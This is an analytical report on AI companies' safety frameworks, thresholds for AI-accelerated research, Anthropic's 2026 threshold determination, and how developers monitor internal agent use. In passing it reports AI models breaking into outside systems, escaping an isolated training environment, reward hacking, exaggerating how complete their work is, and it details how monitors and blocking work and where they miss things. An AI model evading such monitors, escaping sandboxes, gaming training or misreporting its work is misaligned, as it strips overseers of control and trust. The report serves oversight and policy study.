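Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company runs automated tests on a frontier model before releasing it. Each test has a score, chosen in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the results, but isn't bound by them, in deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs closer study, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed, a further report covers the planned safeguards and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the process.

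Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. For AI research, Google also looks at how much its own progress has sped up. This is good evidence of what the model can do, because Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does. In biology, by contrast, an attacker may try harder than Google to get a dangerous ability out of a model.

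### The thresholds in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, contains one threshold for AI research and two ways to meet it. The first is full substitution: Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration". Let g be the rate of progress in AI capabilities that Anthropic observes or expects, e the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and f the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The condition is

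g ≥ 2 × max(e, f).

Automation of research or engineering must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must point to further acceleration. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. At the doubled rate, two years of progress happen in one, and the scale grows 9² = 81-fold.

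This threshold replaced two older levels. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up the growth in effective scale. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write a case that identified the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explained how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4 but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped both levels. The current text says it may be sensible to add an earlier threshold that is easier to measure, which is roughly what AI R&D-4 was.

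Anthropic has since revised the new threshold twice. The February version defined the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant doubling either the growth in capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities, and called this a clarification. Doubling researchers' productivity falls well short of doubling the pace of progress. If Kwa's estimate of researchers' uplift is right, Anthropic might already have crossed the productivity version of the threshold in the spring.

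The July revision excludes cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI keeps it at the old rate, then AI has doubled the pace from what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed in that case, because a flat trend gives little reason to expect acceleration. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

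OpenAI has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model brings about a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

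OpenAI's top level is therefore much further away than Anthropic's. Greenblatt's rule implies that, with compute unchanged, a fivefold speedup requires a researcher uplift of about 19, compared with about 3.5 for a doubling. A company whose models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates Anthropic's are, would be close to Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's lagging indicator.

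OpenAI's text dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that no model in that family reached High for self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and placed GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model at High. This implies that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had not reached that level, though an unreleased model may have.

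Google DeepMind also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google gives no number for "substantially", so an outsider can't tell whether a model has reached the acceleration level.

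METR's comparison covers twelve companies, none of them Chinese. Amazon, Microsoft and the coding company Magic also cover AI research in their policies. The policies of Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Naver, Cohere and G42 did not list it in December 2025, although xAI's and Naver's cover loss of control more generally.

### What each kind of threshold can detect in time

These thresholds rely on three kinds of evidence, and some of it arrives much earlier than the rest.

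| Evidence | Thresholds that use it | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in tests | OpenAI's High level; the leading indicator for Critical | Before release, if the tests resemble real research |
| Replacement of staff | Anthropic's full substitution; Google's automation level | Before anyone loses their job, but only when AI can do all of the work |
| Pace of progress | Anthropic's dramatic acceleration; Google's acceleration level; OpenAI's lagging indicator | After the speedup has begun, unless the company acts on a forecast |

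Tests are the only evidence a company can gather before its staff start using a model. OpenAI defines its High threshold by a model's effect on researchers, but its system card for GPT-6.2 lists evaluations for assessing whether the model meets it. Success on single tasks is weak evidence of how much faster research becomes. Google expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into its workflows than from a model alone, so testing only the model could miss it.

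A test also needs a clear passing mark, and OpenAI's leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist", doesn't have one. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, points out that models already outperform people in narrow parts of research. If OpenAI means something more than that, it would need to explain what.

Thresholds based on replacing staff are easier to understand but are crossed late. If AI did 90% of the research work and made research ten times faster overall, it would still not have fully replaced the staff. Anthropic avoids this problem only because its threshold has a second condition, and Google only because it has a lower level for acceleration.

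The pace of progress reflects every way AI speeds up research, including the tools and working habits that tests leave out. But it is a lagging indicator, because a company has to wait for the data. Suppose OpenAI's models began to improve five times as fast as in 2024 and the company took three months to confirm it. In that time, it would make as much progress as it would have made in 15 months at the 2024 rate. OpenAI's example of such a pace is one new model generation every four weeks, so about three generations would appear before the company confirmed the speedup.

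Anthropic partly solves this by counting expected progress as well as observed progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in November, when it told investors that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A forecast gives earlier warning but is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement.

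### What crossing a threshold triggers

Companies differ more in how they respond to crossing a threshold than in how they define it. RAND, an American research institute, defines security levels for model weights (a model's trained parameters) by the strength of the attackers each level should stop, and both Anthropic and Google refer to these levels.

| Response | Anthropic | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind |
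|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Research projects on much stronger security, with no fixed level | OpenAI's High standard | A Critical standard, which the framework leaves open | RAND level 3 for acceleration and 4 for automation, or whatever Google judges adequate |
| Written risk case | Risk Report, with outside review | Report on safeguards | Report on safeguards | Safety case (an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) |
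| Limits on deployment | None specific to this threshold | Safeguards before deployment | Safeguards during development as well | Internal approval before external and high-risk internal deployment |
| Pause | Only under certain conditions about competitors | No | Until OpenAI has specified safeguards | None stated, though further development requires adequate security |
| Disclosure | Public Risk Report, with redactions | Summary of results for major releases | Summary of results for major releases | Aims to inform governments of material risks it has not mitigated |

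The most concrete requirement is to protect the model's weights. This makes sense because a thief could use a model that speeds up AI research to catch up. But protecting the weights doesn't slow the developer's own research.

For a model at High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework lists security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For High in self-improvement, it lists only security controls, although a general rule requires adequate safeguards before deployment at any High level. OpenAI did more than the minimum for GPT-6.2 Astra by increasing monitoring and checking the model's alignment, but Mowshowitz doubts that these steps would be enough when it matters most.

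Anthropic's policy has two lists of responses. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do:

- run ambitious research projects on security
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- become better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounty program (which pays outsiders for finding them)
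- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside party

Much of this doesn't depend on the threshold, since Anthropic started or finished it before declaring the threshold met. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the jailbreak goal, which focused on chemical and biological weapons, on October 6.

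If a model crosses the threshold and a Risk Report on it leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, Anthropic must get an outside review of the report. The reviewers receive a version that omits only what the law requires, or what Anthropic must withhold to protect its legal rights. They may publish their disagreements but can't block anything. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

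The other list, of what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, is much stricter. A developer would have to make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could either. Anthropic explicitly does not commit to meeting this standard by itself.

### Does any framework make a company stop using its own model for AI research?

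None of the three largest frameworks permanently prohibits a company from using a model for its own AI research, or limits how much faster that research may become. Their stops are temporary or conditional, and end when the company has adequate safeguards or its competitors' position changes.

OpenAI's Critical level comes closest. It requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This most naturally means development of the model that crossed the threshold. The framework also calls for stronger safeguards before internal use of such a model, but it doesn't clearly require researchers to stop using it to build the next one.

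OpenAI has already had to apply the same rule in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in its upcoming model Astra. It tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls, while work that met them could continue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, less than four weeks later. Some teams had to wait, but the response was far short of what most people would understand by halting development. A Critical finding for self-improvement could well lead to a similar partial pause.

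Google requires internal approval before any high-risk internal deployment, which could include letting agents do AI research. If the remaining risk were too high, the company would have to hold back or restrict that use. But Google explicitly exempts further development from the deployment safeguards. Approval also depends on the risk of severe harm, which may be low even when research is moving very fast.

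Anthropic promises in its policy to delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it can make that argument or loses its lead. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

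Anthropic's two promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The first applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and the second only if every competitor is careful. Yet faster AI research worries people most in this kind of race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

Even a company that kept all of these promises might not slow down much. Suppose its research runs at twice the old pace and it stops for one month to install safeguards. In that year, it still makes as much progress as it would have made in 22 months at the old pace. The safeguards might make that progress considerably safer, which would be a good reason to require them, but most of the acceleration would remain.

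### Alarms that companies can reset

Supporters say thresholds give a company early warning, so it has time to prepare. OpenAI describes reaching its High threshold as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and says that by then it must have made significant progress on the safety and security work its Critical threshold will require. Strong security can take longer to build than a new model, so early warning is valuable even if AI development doesn't slow down. Anthropic says public goals force teams to prioritize work that conflicts with commercial deadlines.

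Some evidence supports this view. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, even Mowshowitz, a critic, credits Anthropic's policy with producing stronger safeguards and getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks. California and New York later put the idea into law. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but according to the passage METR quotes, developers define the thresholds themselves.

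Critics mainly object that the company that would have to slow down also decides what the threshold means and whether a model has reached it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works. According to the May critique of OpenAI's threshold, outside organizations had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest update to Google's framework, likewise finds that the framework relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

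Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause is the best test of whether a company will keep a promise to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that unilateral commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do.

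Anthropic's reason is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and careful developers would lose influence and the chance to do safety research at the frontier. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake.

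The argument is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and already had competitors. Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before any pause had put it at a disadvantage. It did so two weeks after admitting how hard it had become to show that its models were below AI R&D-4. Crossing that level would not by itself have required a pause, since Anthropic could have written the risk case instead, and it had already promised similar reports for its strongest models. Still, the pause that Anthropic removed was the only part of the policy that would have directly slowed its research.

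Anthropic did keep the requirement for a written risk case. Version 3.0 requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and later versions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review. The later revisions of the threshold also did not let Anthropic avoid crossing it, since the company declared it met four months after the last revision. This suggests that voluntary thresholds can get a company to test, report and improve its security, but are much less reliable at getting it to stop.

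Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the old promise and that breaking it makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks already made some safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly, keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google recommends its highest security level only on the understanding that the whole field adopts it.

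## How Anthropic judged whether it had crossed its threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the AI research threshold in its safety policy, after concluding for most of the year that it had not. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research staff, or if the pace of progress doubles and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

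Anthropic published its judgments in system cards (technical documents released with new models), in broader reviews such as its August *Risk Report* (2026), and in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. Zinner compared versions of the prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Not close to automating AI research |
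| June | Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 | Well below human engineers and on the expected trend |
| August | Anthropic's Risk Report on its models as of July 15 | Not met, but with less confidence than before |
| September 1 | Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 | Not met |
| November 2 | First amended prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | Plausibly crossed by July 15 |
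| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amended prospectus | Met, based on expected progress |

### Saturated tests and a survey of 16 people

Anthropic used to rely on automated tests of separate research tasks, such as making training code run faster. A model that fails these short, clearly specified tasks can't replace a researcher, but the tests stop being useful once models pass nearly all of them. By September, recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of the tests, and Anthropic didn't run them for Mythos 5.1.

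Most of the tests had already reached this point by February, so Anthropic based its Risk Report mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 1% would both have chosen it, so even 16 such answers could not establish that the risk was very low.

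Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It warned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, since one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

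Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. If METR had only had Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. This is a problem for models deployed only inside the company, because they have no record of public use.

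METR's most important objection was to the February report's argument, which considered whether a model could fully automate AI research. AI could speed up research a great deal without fully automating it, for example if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction. METR recommended that Anthropic also publish earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency or in spending on research inputs.

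Anthropic had the right to veto publication of this review. It did not use it, and it made no redactions.

### What CoBench can and cannot show

Anthropic needed a harder test, so it built CoBench from problems that its engineers had solved. According to the system card for Mythos 5.1, the tested model receives the code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at an earlier date, and has to find the root cause of the problem. A model then grades the answer against the cause that the engineers identified, which the tested model can't see.

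Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and perhaps much higher. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% in August, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. On a slightly larger set of problems in September, Mythos 5.1 scored higher than Mythos 5 but slightly lower than Opus 5.

These scores are good evidence against full substitution, because a model that could do the work of all Anthropic's researchers should find most of the causes they found. But reaching 85% would not prove that a model could replace them, because the test leaves out much of research. In the test, someone has already noticed the problem and decided it is worth solving, and the records needed to solve it are usually available.

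CoBench is much less informative about acceleration. An engineer whose model finds the right cause 60% of the time may already work much faster, and a score of 85% doesn't mark any particular change in the company's pace. Small differences in score are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work, even though it scored lower. Anthropic suggests that the lower score is due to Mythos 5.1's tendency to cut its investigations short.

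Anthropic also collects mistakes that its models make in everyday internal use. It found that Mythos 5.1 often states guesses as facts when it could easily check them, exaggerates how complete its work is, fails to verify important claims and ignores key instructions. Sometimes it keeps repeating an action that isn't working, or destroys its own work. These mistakes are a good reason to think people still have to supervise the model closely. However, Anthropic published no specific examples, so outsiders can't judge how serious or common the mistakes are. A list of mistakes also isn't enough to estimate productivity, since a careless assistant can still save a lot of time. Mowshowitz writes that the limitations in the similar list for Mythos 5.2 don't seem very hard to overcome.

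METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found a similar pattern. The model did particularly well in a competition to train a small language model quickly, but it was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR tentatively concluded that the model's capabilities were not enough by themselves to fully automate AI research and development or drastically accelerate it. METR based this conclusion mostly on information from Anthropic and had ten business days of access for its own tests. It said it was not checking whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

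Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. The two findings are compatible because the later one also drew on newer models and company-wide data. But they show that a test of one model may reveal little about the pace of progress at a company that uses many.

### A single jump or a steeper trend

To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic mainly uses its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates together how hard each test is and how capable each test-taker is. Anthropic draws a line through the scores of its best models over time and checks whether newer models score above it.

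Mythos Preview was well above the line in April. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. It was still unclear whether progress had sped up or had only jumped once.

It takes time to tell a one-time jump from a faster trend. Suppose the old trend was 10 points a year. After six months, a one-time jump of 5 points and a doubling of the trend would both put the newest model 10 points above the starting point. After a year, the jump would put it 15 points above and the doubled trend 20. Until then, a company that is accelerating can reasonably believe it has only seen a one-time jump.

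In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been "a one-time event" that raised the whole trend without making it steeper. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, compared with 160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5, and was about as far above the old trend line as other recent models. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.2 to 169.0, which is far wider than the differences between the models' scores.

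In November, after adding Mythos 5.2 and a newer internal model to its data, Anthropic wrote that a change of slope now fits better than a jump. It estimated that capabilities were improving 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. About six weeks earlier, in the system card for Opus 5.5, it had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz.

The interval comes from refitting the index many times. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refitted it 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the tests. If it did the same for Mythos 5.2, the refits show how much the result depends on which tests are included. In 32 of the 100 refits, progress was at least twice as fast as before.

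This does not mean there was a 32% chance that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because refitting does not account for the possibility that the tests as a group measure progress poorly, or for uncertainty about how much of the speedup is due to AI. The index is still the best of Anthropic's published evidence on acceleration because it measures what the threshold is about, but it lags behind the research.

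### Did Anthropic cross the threshold by July?

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold but wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment", as SiliconANGLE reports. Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer distinguished between models and because it saw early signs of acceleration.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly but did not plan to release Model 2, which appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model. A company's own researchers can still use a model that it doesn't release to customers. According to The Indian Express, METR later found that unreleased models, including Model 2, caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic.

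According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the August report that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed its models had since been a key factor in keeping progress at the faster rate.

METR's November review covered this part of the August report, and METR could read the unredacted version. It calculated that the figures in that version implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the number was to 2. The gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. It added that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not.

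How the policy defines normal progress may partly explain this. The pace must be double the fastest that Anthropic achieved without AI or double what it would now expect without AI, whichever is higher. If people also make research faster, the second figure rises. Suppose progress was 1.97 times as fast as before and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, which is METR's guess for October. Without AI, the pace would have been

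1 + 0.2 × 0.97 ≈ 1.19

times the old one. Doubling that would take a pace of about 2.39 times the old one, and 1.97 falls well short. If AI's share was smaller in July, the required pace would have been higher still.

Measured only against the old trend, Anthropic's pace was almost exactly at the threshold in July. The policy's wording seems to favor the stricter calculation, but that calculation depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy alongside METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's pace and wrote in November that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

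If Anthropic crossed its threshold by July 15, it took almost four months to declare it. At twice the old pace, nearly eight months' worth of normal progress would have happened in that time. Outsiders could not have noticed sooner because Anthropic had redacted many of its leading indicators from the public report.

### Two statements in two days

Anthropic judged whether Mythos 5.2 met the threshold in its system card of November 9, and judged the company's overall direction in its filing of November 10, so the two documents do not contradict each other, although they appear to. For the policy to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling. The company based its decision on its general pace and its forecasts for later models, not on what its current models had already shown.

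Both statements can therefore be true. For example, Anthropic might observe a pace of 1.88 times the old one, which is short of a doubling, and expect 2.2 times once its next models are in use. Some of those models may already have existed. Mowshowitz identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of an internal model called Model 3, and METR's estimate of 1.9 also included the newer Model 4.

The filing also does not declare that any particular model has crossed the threshold. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, had asked whether Anthropic would formally announce by May 2027 that a model had crossed one of its next thresholds. FutureSearch treated the filing as a strong precursor to such an announcement, but not enough to settle the question.

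The two statements are consistent, but the judgment on Mythos 5.2 could still be wrong. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's informal risk judgments usually lead to good decisions but objects strongly to this one. Mowshowitz argues that if the threshold is 2 and a third of the refits reach it, Anthropic can't rule out a crossing and should treat the model as having crossed. METR had published its own estimate of about 1.9 days earlier.

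Anthropic already takes this cautious approach in biology, but it did not do so in AI research. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it can't be fully confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. It assumes that the model can, and it applies the matching safeguards.

Safeguards for biology already exist, so assuming the worst there requires little extra from Anthropic. The responses to the AI research threshold are less concrete, and declaring it met changes what the company has to report. This may explain why Anthropic treats the two cases differently, but uncertainty about AI research is still just as much a reason for caution. If the stricter calculation is right, though, the critics' case is weaker than it looks from the refits, because Mythos 5.2 would have needed a pace well above 2.

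METR's tests of an early version of Mythos 5.2 don't settle the dispute. METR found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably couldn't fully automate Anthropic's AI research, though it wasn't certain. It also relayed Anthropic's statement that the model solved "a clear majority" of a set of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. This evidence is mostly about whether the model could fully replace human researchers, which would take much more capability than doubling the pace of research.

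Anthropic's main defense is that nobody can measure acceleration as it happens. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat. In September, Anthropic had warned that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to measure very recent acceleration.

Anthropic became more open about this as it revised its prospectus. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) dates the first public version to October 26 and the first amendment to November 2. In the first version, Anthropic warned that it might notice a major speedup only after the fact. In the amendment, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

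These changes don't necessarily reflect new research findings. US regulators often ask companies to expand their descriptions of risks, although The National Law Review cautions that not every revision is made at their request. Companies also have a strong reason to be frank in a prospectus, because they can be sued if it misleads investors.

Basing the decision on expected progress is a sensible response to slow indicators, but it left outsiders with almost nothing to check. As Zinner points out, the filing names no future models and gives neither the size nor the timing of the speedup that Anthropic expects. METR's published assessment doesn't supply these details either, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts. Readers therefore can't tell whether the November decision came early, late or at the right time. A less candid company could also use this approach to put off a decision by forecasting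 slower progress.

### What has followed the determination

Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still assessing the underlying data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that more reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August Risk Report. Someone who read only the company's safety publications would have seen the system card's finding that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold and might have missed the filing.

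McCandlish promised on November 5 that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where the company stands against its policy and new steps to strengthen safety and security. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had planned that by the time it reached the threshold, its models would be much harder to steal and it would be monitoring all of its critical AI development. Anthropic could use the analysis to show how much of this is in place.

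The determination doesn't by itself require Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic promised to delay while it has a clear lead, but this requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the threshold. In November, OpenAI released a model that it rates High for self-improvement. High is a lower bar than Anthropic's threshold, but the release makes such evidence hard to find. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors doesn't clearly apply either, since nobody has shown that all of them can make strong safety arguments.

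The policy requires Anthropic to explain its reasoning, and the company's next Risk Report is due by about February 2027. If that report covers a model that has crossed the threshold but is too heavily redacted for readers to judge, an outside review would be required, and the reviewers could examine the unpublished forecasts behind the November decision.

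## Monitoring how a developer uses its own models

Reaching Anthropic's AI research threshold did not by itself limit what the company's researchers may do with Claude. A measure meant to slow a developer's own research has to affect how the company uses its models day to day. Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor that use, and have done so much more closely since they disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. But they built their monitoring systems to catch models that misbehave, and a model that speeds up AI research at a researcher's request is working as intended.

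### What the companies monitor

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines what a model has already done, from blocking, which stops an action before it takes effect.

In asynchronous monitoring, one model reads the logs of another model's work. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, describes two such monitors, both based on Claude Opus models. One reads only what the working model wrote, and the other also reads the request. In the period the report covers, the monitors checked all sessions of some kinds and a small sample of others. A second stage removes false alarms, and about 50 cases a week reach human researchers. Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents by the end of August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*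 (2026).

Logs also help a company find out what happened after something goes wrong. An Anthropic agent that no monitor covered deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that would confirm this.

Monitors can block actions on a very large scale. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it ran. That month it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. As KultureGeek's *Claude dirige déjà 26 % de la recherche d'Anthropic* points out, this low rate doesn't prove that the agents behave well, because it also depends on how many dangerous actions the monitor recognizes. Anthropic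 uses blocking for harm that must be stopped immediately, such as an attempt to copy a model's weights, and relies on later review for slower, reversible problems. Automated reviewers also check changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

OpenAI described its monitoring system on October 29. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains its layers. Classifiers that need little computing power first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. All internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, goes straight to the second model. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the system, reports that for sensitive work, a final layer compares the transcript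 with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face with the new monitors running. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. A real case in September is better evidence, because OpenAI ran the replay itself on an incident it had already studied. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

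Both companies also check the training process. Anthropic looks for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of this. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. OpenAI considers signs of misbehavior during training when deciding whether to continue a run, according to its *How we measure alignment*.

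Independent reviews in 2026 found gaps in what both companies' monitoring covered. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported several gaps at OpenAI, which says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards.

### Misbehavior and purpose

In March, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's monitor looked for behavior that conflicted with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. But an agent that speeds up pretraining code at an engineer's request is doing what the user intends and breaks no company rule, so checking for misbehavior does not show whether a model is doing capability research.

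| | Capability research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| The model does as asked | An agent makes pretraining code 20% faster: no alarm | An agent fixes a payroll program: no alarm |
| The model misbehaves | An agent fakes the result of a training experiment: alarm | An agent deletes a colleague's files: alarm |

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss the acceleration, because it would catch everything in the bottom row and nothing in the top row, and the acceleration comes from the top left cell. OpenAI's system has one agent that investigates security incidents and another that investigates misbehavior researchers may want to study, but neither is assigned to detect when research is moving too fast.

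Better monitoring may even accelerate AI research further, because a company can delegate more work to agents when an automated system checks them. Anthropic's monitor checked a billion decisions in August. At five seconds per decision, people would have needed about 1.4 million hours to approve them all, which is a month's work for more than 8,000 people. Without automated checks, Anthropic would have had to run far fewer agents or accept much more risk.

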